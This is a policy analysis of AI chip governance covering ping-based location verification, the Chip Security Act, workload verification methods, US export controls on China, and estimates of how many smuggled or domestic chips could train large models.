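The method needs a trusted "landmark" server at a known location and a chip with a secret key that never leaves it. The server picks a long random number, starts a clock and sends the number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the resulting code, which no other chip could produce. The server stops the clock and checks the code against the public half of the key, which the manufacturer recorded when it made the chip. The number is new each time, so the chip's owner cannot replay an old reply.

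Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A chip that replies within one millisecond is at most about 100 km away. It is probably nearer, because cables bend, switches delay traffic and the chip takes time to sign its reply. An owner can delay a reply but cannot speed up light, so a quick reply is much stronger evidence of where the chip is than a slow one. If a government suspects a private radio link, it should allow 150 km per millisecond instead of 100, because radio waves travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass.

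Suppose the register lists a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark is across the strait in Singapore. The chip replies in 1.2 milliseconds, so it is no more than 120 km from the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds by fibre or 13 by radio. Any reply faster than 13 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it, even if congestion has slowed the reply a little.

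Hanoi is harder because it is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, and ordinary congestion could cause a false alarm. The forum post *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* also raises this problem. Repeating the test helps because congestion can only add time, so the fastest of a hundred replies gives the tightest limit. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Even so, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it.

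Satellite navigation cannot reliably show where a chip is, because its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

The delay method is vulnerable because it relies on a key stored in the chip. An owner who copied the key could send the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Johor to answer the pings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem. (Forwarding each ping to the chip in China would not work, because the extra distance would show up in the delay.) In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests, so it is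 unclear whether the method could tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

Older chips are also harder to check. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports signed self-reporting only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the generations that followed the H100. A second processor mounted beside an older chip could send the reports in its place, but the owner could separate the two unless the mounting were tamper-proof.

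### When a chip does not answer

A chip that stops responding to pings may be broken, switched off, in storage or in a data centre with no internet connection, or it may be in China with an owner who blocks the pings. Officials cannot tell which from the lack of response alone, but they can compare the number of unresponsive chips with the normal failure rate. At the 5 per cent a year that CNAS assumed, a firm with 20,000 chips would lose about 19 a week. The authority can wait for a recycler to confirm that 19 unresponsive chips are scrap, but it should send someone to check if 2,000 stop responding in the same week.

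Scrap records would help to catch a smuggler who removes only a few chips at a time. The authority also needs to set a deadline, for example 14 days, for owners to restore contact with a chip or show it to an inspector. Without a deadline, a smuggler could leave the chip offline indefinitely and never fail a test.

### Pings, audits and the owner's word

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a September study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the study covered physical inspections, chips sent by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included pings, satellite signals and guesses based on the networks a chip connects to. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods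 fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. This counts against CNAS's suggestion that owners post selected chips to a regional office.

The CSET team compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is plausible because pinging all 20.2 million frontier chips once a week would take about a billion short messages a year, which a modest number of servers could handle, whereas every inspection needs staff, travel and access to the building. But the result is about value for money, and pings could be better value in every scenario while still missing most smuggled chips.

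Inspections are more reliable for any one chip. An inspector can see that the chip is there, test its key and check whether another device is answering for it. Inspections are also much more intrusive, because the inspector sees the hall's layout and how much equipment the owner has. CSET recommends using them to follow up leads from the pings. A written statement from the owner costs almost nothing and reveals little, but a smuggler will be willing to sign a false one. It is useful mainly because a false statement can be easier to prosecute than a missing chip.

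American investigators have placed hidden tracking devices in some shipments they already suspected, according to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*. This can produce good evidence for a trial, but it would be useless as a routine check on millions of chips, since owners would soon learn to look for the trackers.

CSET cautiously favours location checks. It expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost that is "feasible but non-trivial", but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. Nobody knows how much smuggling there is. Tavenner quotes an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise notes that the true total is twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times as much if 90 per cent is hidden.

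CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, then let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require the best one after a testing period. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. This is sensible because a smuggler who buys a chip second-hand is very unlikely to report the purchase. CSET would have an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip company that ran them would be checking its own customers.

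Nvidia's present system falls short of this. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool helps customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to about half a per cent of the world's frontier stock. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused.

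Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill left the choice of technology open, and its supporters said the technology already existed. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version with longer deadlines. The table uses Rehman's comparison of the two versions, and its last column assumes that the March version becomes law in December 2026.

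| Duty of the Commerce Department | May 2025 | March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

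The department could move faster than these limits require. But if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling sixfold a year for four years, a project that needs 29,000 H100s today would need about 22 by December 2030. Tracking large shipments would then do little to stop it.

The March text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as software, firmware (the chip's built-in software), hardware or a physical measure. Both periodic audits at the buyer's approved site and pings would qualify. The department decides which to require. It should not accept company attestations alone, since they are no harder to fake than the inventory software CSET rejected. Rehman also reasonably objects to the word "periodic", which would allow inspections on a fixed timetable.

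The reporting rule is better drafted. Under the March text, a report is due if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination after a reasonable time for repairs, so a chip that doesn't respond would count as failing the check. The text would also let the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, and it should be, because a ping is of little use to officials who don't know where the chip ought to be.

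The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

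Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation would be weak evidence on its own. But Nvidia imposed its own location tool on foreign cloud companies less than three weeks later, and CSET independently found pings feasible. It is therefore hard to defend calling the method infeasible, and fairer to call it untested, because no outsider has checked how Nvidia's tool performs and nobody has run a compulsory system against owners determined to defeat it. This is a reason to test the method quickly, as CSET recommends, but it does not justify doubling the deadlines.

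By December the Chip Security Act was part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defence bill's text of 8 December includes the Act and two other measures on chip exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include them. The defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, so the Act was close to becoming law. Negotiators could also change the March deadlines.

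### From location to use

A chip can be where the register lists it and still be training a forbidden model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. CSET's work contradicts the article's other claim, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but the point about Singapore is correct because a location ping would look the same in either case.

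Workload verification tries to fill this gap. The methods differ greatly in readiness.

| Method | State of development | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing logs | Cloud providers already keep them | Chip-hours per customer | What the chips computed |
| Classifying jobs by power and traffic | Works in cooperative tests | Whether a job looks like training | Training in disguise |
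| Re-running part of a training record | Research proposal | That a declared run happened as described | Other, undeclared runs |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Buildable from existing technology | That a group could not efficiently join a large run | Small runs inside the group |
| Attestation of software by the chip | Available on some Nvidia chips | That approved code ran | Tampering by a capable state |
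| Compute meter on the chip | No working prototype | Total operations | What the operations were for |

**Usage logs.** Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips connect, for billing. A provider could therefore warn the authority when a customer's total computation approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, and a warning at half that amount would come at about 3.5 million. This method does not cover companies that own their chips, unless the law makes them keep similar logs.

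With such logs, an authority can add up every chip-hour and see whether enough remain unexplained for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. Suppose a firm owns 30,000 H100s, which gives it 72 million chip-hours over 100 days. It declares 48 million for a permitted training run, 20 million for serving customers and 2 million for repairs, leaving 2 million unexplained. Those could supply about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well short of 10^25 but almost three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If officials also could not verify the hours declared for serving customers, the possible hidden run would grow to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

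Software can look for signs of training in a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 computing jobs would mislabel about 500, so a flag should lead to a question rather than a penalty. The users in that test were not trying to hide anything, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against developers who disguise training as something else. Accuracy also falls when a run is spread over several providers.

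Power use alone is a cruder signal. Ansari says that training the BLOOM model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. An electricity meter would show this draw, but a weather simulation can look much the same. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

Shavit's proposal for snapshots and training transcripts would allow a more exact test. An inspector would start from one snapshot of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training with the data in the transcript, and check whether the result matches the following snapshot. The inspector would have to allow for small differences, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

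The earlier run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $96 million. If the firm invented a tenth of the record to free its chips for another project, the inspector would need to repeat 29 randomly chosen stretches to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. This would cost about $28 million if the record had 100 stretches, or about $280,000 if it had 10,000. More frequent snapshots make the check much cheaper, but each one takes about a terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters, so 10,000 would take about 10 petabytes. The inspector could reduce the storage needed by picking stretches during training, so that the firm could delete older snapshots.

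The inspector also needs somewhere to do the work. A national authority could use a locked room at the developer's site, but two rival states would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak the model, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". A perfect match proves only that the declared run is genuine, so the chip accounts also have to show that no chips were free for an undeclared run.

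Chips that train one model together must exchange far more data than a chatbot sends out as text. An authority could therefore hinder large training runs without blocking chatbots by letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restricting the group's connection to the outside. It would not need to see any code to do this.

Suppose the limit is one megabyte per second. If the group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it needs 0.4 megabytes per second, so it can serve its users. To join a larger training run, it would have to share updates to the model. For a model with 500 billion parameters, these come to about a terabyte and would take nearly 12 days to send once, while ordinary training shares updates at every step. Even if the developer compressed the updates a hundredfold, each exchange would take almost three hours.

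The limit is promising but imperfect. Better compression would weaken it, and video services need far more bandwidth than text services. On its own, a group of 128 H100s could also perform about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, which is below all the training thresholds in the earlier table but enough to fine-tune a dangerous model. The group could also legitimately produce text that a hidden project elsewhere could use as training data.

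A more ambitious design puts a secure processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a case that detects tampering. The processor could monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, save snapshots and control which other chips the AI chip may contact. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari is less optimistic, saying such designs still need research and noting that published work has not established how much they would slow the chip.

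**Attestation and metering.** Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode, Confidential Computing, in which they can prove that they are running particular code without revealing the data. Two parties could agree in advance that only certain programs may run. An authority could also use this mode to confirm that the model a company offers customers is the one in the capability register. This is the most mature on-chip method, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by a state that has them in its own laboratory.

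A meter that counts operations would be harder to build. The H100 already has counters for its operations and data traffic, but they were designed for finding faults, and software can access them too easily. One alternative is to spread 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent, so the obstacle is security rather than space. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. A project that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

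For the next few years, a regulator will have to rely on logs, chip accounts and visits, perhaps with traffic limits. These may be enough for checking domestic companies, but they are much weaker for treaty inspectors checking a foreign government that controls both the logs and the building.

### Privacy, security and remote shut-off

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that a ping does not expose a chip's exact position or the data it is processing. The authority already has the address of any registered chip, but pings would also give it a record of when each chip is online, which is one more trade secret to protect. The operator should therefore keep the result of each check and delete the detailed timings after a short period.

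Workload checks expose more of a company's confidential information than location checks do. Logs show how much compute a customer uses, and re-running a workload requires the training data and model weights. It would be sensible to start with methods that need no access to code, and to ask for a re-run only when the compute records do not match.

The fear of remote shut-off is harder to answer. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and be turned off remotely. Nvidia's slogan in this debate is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Critics have good reason to worry about kill switches in particular, because if one signing key could disable thousands of chips, anyone who stole it could shut down hospitals and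 banks as well as AI laboratories.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a ping only prompts a chip to identify itself. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause would not stop Nvidia from building one voluntarily or a later law from requiring one.

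Such a law is a real possibility, because Foster has said that he intends to propose licences for operating advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Several metering designs would give each chip an allowance of operations and stop it when the allowance ran out. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 with an allowance of 10^21 operations would run for about 29 days, and its owner would then need a new allowance from the issuer. Such controls would be a powerful tool against unauthorised training, but they would also give whoever ran them power over foreign buyers' economies.

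Congress could reassure those buyers by putting the ping in open-source firmware that their own engineers can examine, and by changing the clause to prohibit remote shut-off outright. But that prohibition would also rule out Foster's operating licences, so Congress would have to choose between earning foreign customers' trust and keeping the ability to stop the chips.

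## Restricting training abroad through export controls and market access

A country can enforce a training permit only if its courts can reach the people or the machines involved. Under clause 38 of ControlAI's British draft, nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. The offences apply if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK, and they extend to people abroad who direct or cause that activity.

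Suppose a London laboratory rents 29,000 H100s in Norway for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If its engineers design and supervise the run from London, a court could find that a substantial part of the technical work took place in Britain, even though all the computation happened in Norway. The laboratory could probably escape the law by moving those engineers to Oslo. An American company that trains its models in Texas and has only a sales office in London would commit no offence by training them.

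The same clause also weakens the ban on deployment. Clause 9 makes it a crime to deploy or operate a superintelligent system, but a company that served British users from Texas could argue that no substantial part of the activity happened in Britain. The drafters could close this gap by treating supply to users in the United Kingdom as activity there.

Parliament went further in the Bribery Act 2010, which covers bribes that British citizens pay abroad. Prosecutors can also charge a foreign company that does part of its business in Britain with failing to prevent bribery anywhere in the world. A similar clause on AI would deter British researchers from joining a forbidden project overseas, but it would do little to stop a project with no British staff. Investigators would also still need another government's help to enter the data centre.

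### How American law follows a chip

The United States can control more activity abroad because its export law applies to goods as well as people. If a Malaysian company buys an American server and resells it to a buyer in China, the resale needs an American licence even though both parties are outside the United States.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a second rule, the foreign direct product rule, matters more. It applies American export law to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that relies on equipment made with such technology or software. An Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore subject to American law even if it never enters the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access kept the provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

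The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to order chips from foreign foundries. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and the rule removes some ways of showing this when the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country. In 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component that TSMC had made despite the controls.

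American police cannot raid a data centre in Johor, so the main penalty for a foreign company is the loss of future supplies. The Commerce Department can add it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. This threat works much better on a cloud company that needs next year's chips than on a secret project that already has all the chips it needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security now also threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.

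The current rules are mostly the same for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. In the table, "restricted companies" are those based in these countries or with an ultimate parent there.

| Rule | What it covers | How officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| In force since November 2023, restated May 2026 | Advanced chips for restricted companies, wherever they operate | Licence, normally refused |
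| January 2026 | H200-class chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau | Case by case, with conditions |
| November 2026 | Advanced chips for foreign data centres that give restricted companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing | Licence, case by case |
| November 2026 | Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient has an American parent and the seller reports the shipment |

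The exemption in the last row also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local rivals.

### Lawful sales to China

Until January 2026, American officials presumed they would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a total processing performance of roughly 16,000, but its newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory.

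An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use its chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test the chips' performance before each shipment leaves. It may test a sample, as long as it chooses the sample itself.

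None of these conditions concerns what the buyer trains. A company in Shanghai could use licensed H200s for a run of 10^26 FLOP without testing the model or reporting the run to the US government. The policy aims to keep the United States ahead in computing power, not to require authorisation for dangerous training.

The volume cap is also high relative to a training threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, enough for 17 training runs of that size.

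BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year, so officials would have time to write conditions for each one, such as requiring buyers to report large training runs. But they could not check the reports inside China without Chinese consent, and their only practical response to a breach would be to refuse the next shipment.

The January policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Singapore, officials start from a presumption of denial. Anyone trying to monitor training would want the opposite, because American officials have a much better chance of getting an inspector into a data centre in Singapore than into one in Shanghai.

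### Chinese companies outside China

The rule on foreign subsidiaries dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and took effect on 17 November 2023. Exporters must check where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, as well as where the buyer is located. Without this test, a Chinese developer could order restricted hardware through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

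The test's legal status became uncertain in 2025. In January, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the test to another part of the regulations. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but issued no formal replacement. This left compliance staff at distributors unsure whether the older restriction had also lapsed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere obtained advanced chips on the assumption that no licence was needed.

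On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo about the gap began circulating in Washington. Two days later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement applied to companies with a Chinese parent even if they were outside China. BIS says the requirement had applied continuously since 2023. According to Tech Times, some officials in the administration privately disagreed.

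The agency probably has the better legal argument, since the government had not formally repealed the text. That may not help prosecutors much, because criminal liability under American export law requires a wilful violation, and a distributor could cite the government's announcement that it would not enforce the rule that then contained the restriction.

The guidance also did little about chips that had already arrived. Data centres that had received chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using them "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). That spared customers who may have acted in good faith, but the hardware they received during a year of confusion can go on training models for years.

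### Renting chips in other countries

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American officials took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully rent chips that nobody could lawfully sell to it, for example from a data centre in Malaysia.

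The interim rule of 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre if it knows that the centre will give restricted companies more computing than the limit in the table. If the data centre signs up such a customer later, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires its owner or operator to get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one if they want to keep serving them.

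The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the agency to issue it, according to BIS (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this had no precedent in their experience (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The agency's officials must therefore answer exporters' questions about a rule they did not write, and Morrison Foerster already calls some of its statements about earlier rentals "contestable".

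The limit of about 750 H100s per data centre is low, but it still allows large training runs. In 100 days, 750 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer would need four data centres to reach 10^25 and 39 to reach 10^26. It could also come close to 10^25 at a single site by running 750 chips for a year. Linked data centres count as one if they share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, but a customer could rent separately from four unrelated companies and connect the clusters with its own software. The four companies might not know that they were contributing to the same run.

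A second weakness is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose which products and posts to show. These systems can need large clusters, and a data centre tenant could use the same chips to train a language model at night. The operator would need workload verification to detect this.

The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Export law is poorly suited to this case because the chips never leave the country. A domestic permit would work, since it would cover any training run on American soil, whatever the developer's nationality. The remote-access licence in the defence bill might close the gap sooner, depending on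 the final text.

### How many chips got through

Tavenner puts the estimate of 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 in perspective by comparing it with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. To convert it into training runs, assume that each chip is equal to one H100, runs at 40 per cent utilisation and works for 100 days. Together the chips could then perform

450,000 × 3.5 × 10^21 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP,

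enough for 15 simultaneous runs of 10^26, or about 155 runs of 10^25. This is an upper estimate of their use for training, because the chips have many owners, and most AI computing serves customers. If one chip in five trained large models, the total would fall to three runs of 10^26.

SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. Nanos and colleagues say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.2 million chips. This conversion is rough, and the computing power could be greater because newer chips do more computation per watt.

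| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 in 100 days, all chips training | The same, one chip in five training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, alleged diversions and losses to end of 2025 | 300,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Estimate in Tavenner, 2024 and 2025 | 450,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Nanos and colleagues, to December 2026 | 1,200,000 | 41 | 8 |

The highest figure depends largely on private data, but Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Most of this gap could arise without smuggling. China records where a product was made, whereas Taiwan records where it goes first, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade between the two. The category also includes ordinary servers, which exporters may sell freely.

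The prices of servers arriving in China from Indonesia and Malaysia are better evidence. They averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many of the servers contained advanced AI chips. The chips are unlikely to be licensed H200s, because the January policy covers only exports from the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. An average price cannot show which chips were in a particular shipment, but it gives customs officers a good reason to inspect some of them.

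All three estimates have the same implication for a training threshold, because even the lowest, with only one chip in five used for training, leaves enough compute for two runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

### What prosecutors found, and how late

The largest American case became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. The indictment concerns about $2.5 billion of servers that a company in South-East Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants helped to send many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also allege that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The charges have not been proven, and the $2.5 billion covers all the servers bought, not only those allegedly sent to China.

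At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 10,200 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in 28 days. About ten months passed between those shipments and the charges, so a buyer could have completed ten such runs one after another before the public learned of the case.

Smaller cases took a similar time, becoming public more than a year after the exports began. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme, begun in October 2024, to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that included 400 older A100 chips, the first of which left in October 2024.

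If each chip in the Houston case cost $25,000 and every server in the New York case went to China, the three cases account for about 57,000 chips, roughly an eighth of the 450,000 that Tavenner estimates. Tavenner counts more than ten known schemes, so the total number of detected chips is higher, but these cases are not evidence that prosecutors have found most of the trade.

Some suspected cases of chip diversion have not reached a court. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have gone to China. If a tenth of them did, that would add 24,000 diverted chips, assuming $50,000 per chip including the server.

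Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that smuggling is hard to detect because chip designers often sell through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives a smuggler another opportunity. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, so American officers seldom have a chance to stop them at a border. Feldgoise considers complete prevention impossible and thinks enforcement should aim to break up the large smuggling rings. That goal is reasonable for limiting China's total computing power, but too modest for a treaty or permit system that has to stop a single dangerous run. Location checks could at least shorten the delay before officials learn that chips are missing.

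### Chinese chips and rented capacity

China can get AI chips from domestic manufacturers as well as from smugglers. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each performs roughly 0.8 × 10^15 operations per second, so the planned output equals about 480,000 H100s. Even if Huawei's weaker software and networking limited utilisation to 30 per cent, a full year's production could perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, enough for 12 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

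This was a production target, and shortages of high-bandwidth memory could have kept Huawei well below it. But the target for one year was larger than the estimate of chips smuggled over two years. Even if enforcement stopped all smuggling, China could therefore still train above every threshold now in law if Huawei met a tenth of its target. That tenth, 48,000 H100-equivalents, would reach 10^26 operations in about 80 days at 30 per cent utilisation.

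The response to the November rule gives a first indication of how much capacity Chinese companies were renting. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 6.3 billion chip-hours, or about 720,000 H100s for a year. The contracts probably run for several years, and some of the business may have had little to do with Chinese customers. Still, the figure suggests that lawful renting had become as important to Chinese developers as smuggling.

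SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use foreign data centres for inference. This makes sense under the rule, because a company can split customer requests among many sites of fewer than 750 chips much more easily than it can split a training run.

Unauthorised training becomes harder to detect when it moves from Malaysia to China. A Malaysian data centre keeps billing records, buys American chips and may admit an inspector, whereas outsiders have no comparable access to a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips. The American government may accept this because it wants to reduce China's computing power overall. A government mainly concerned with dangerous training might prefer to let Chinese companies rent capacity abroad if they reported what they trained.

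### Prevention, delay and cost

If the authorities had stopped nine out of ten of the 450,000 smuggled chips, the remaining 45,000 could still have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in 64 days. Export controls therefore cannot prevent a country as large as China from training a model of a given size, unless they stop almost every chip and the country makes none of its own. But they can limit how many runs its developers complete, how many experiments they do beforehand, and how many customers they serve afterwards.

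These limits can still cause a substantial delay. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a developer with fewer chips can wait until the required run fits its cluster. The wait is

delay in years = ln k / ln 6,

where k is the ratio between the chips it would have had without controls and the chips it actually has. With half as many chips (k = 2), the delay is about four and a half months. With a tenth as many, it is about 15 months. If efficiency only doubles every 16 months, the slower rate that Reason Foundation cites, a tenfold shortage causes a delay of more than four years.

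The calculation assumes that the developer learns of better methods as quickly as its rivals. A company short of chips can run fewer experiments, so its own methods would improve more slowly and the delay would grow. But it could also shorten the delay by copying published work or distilling a rival's model. A fifteen-month delay is useful if governments spend it negotiating or improving safety tests, but then they have to treat the controls as temporary.

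The effect on cost matters less for states. At $25,000 each, the 29,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days cost about $725 million. If smugglers added 50 per cent to the price, the bill would rise by about $360 million. A government or a very large company could pay that. A criminal group or a small start-up would have far more difficulty, and would also have to find a seller willing to deal with it.

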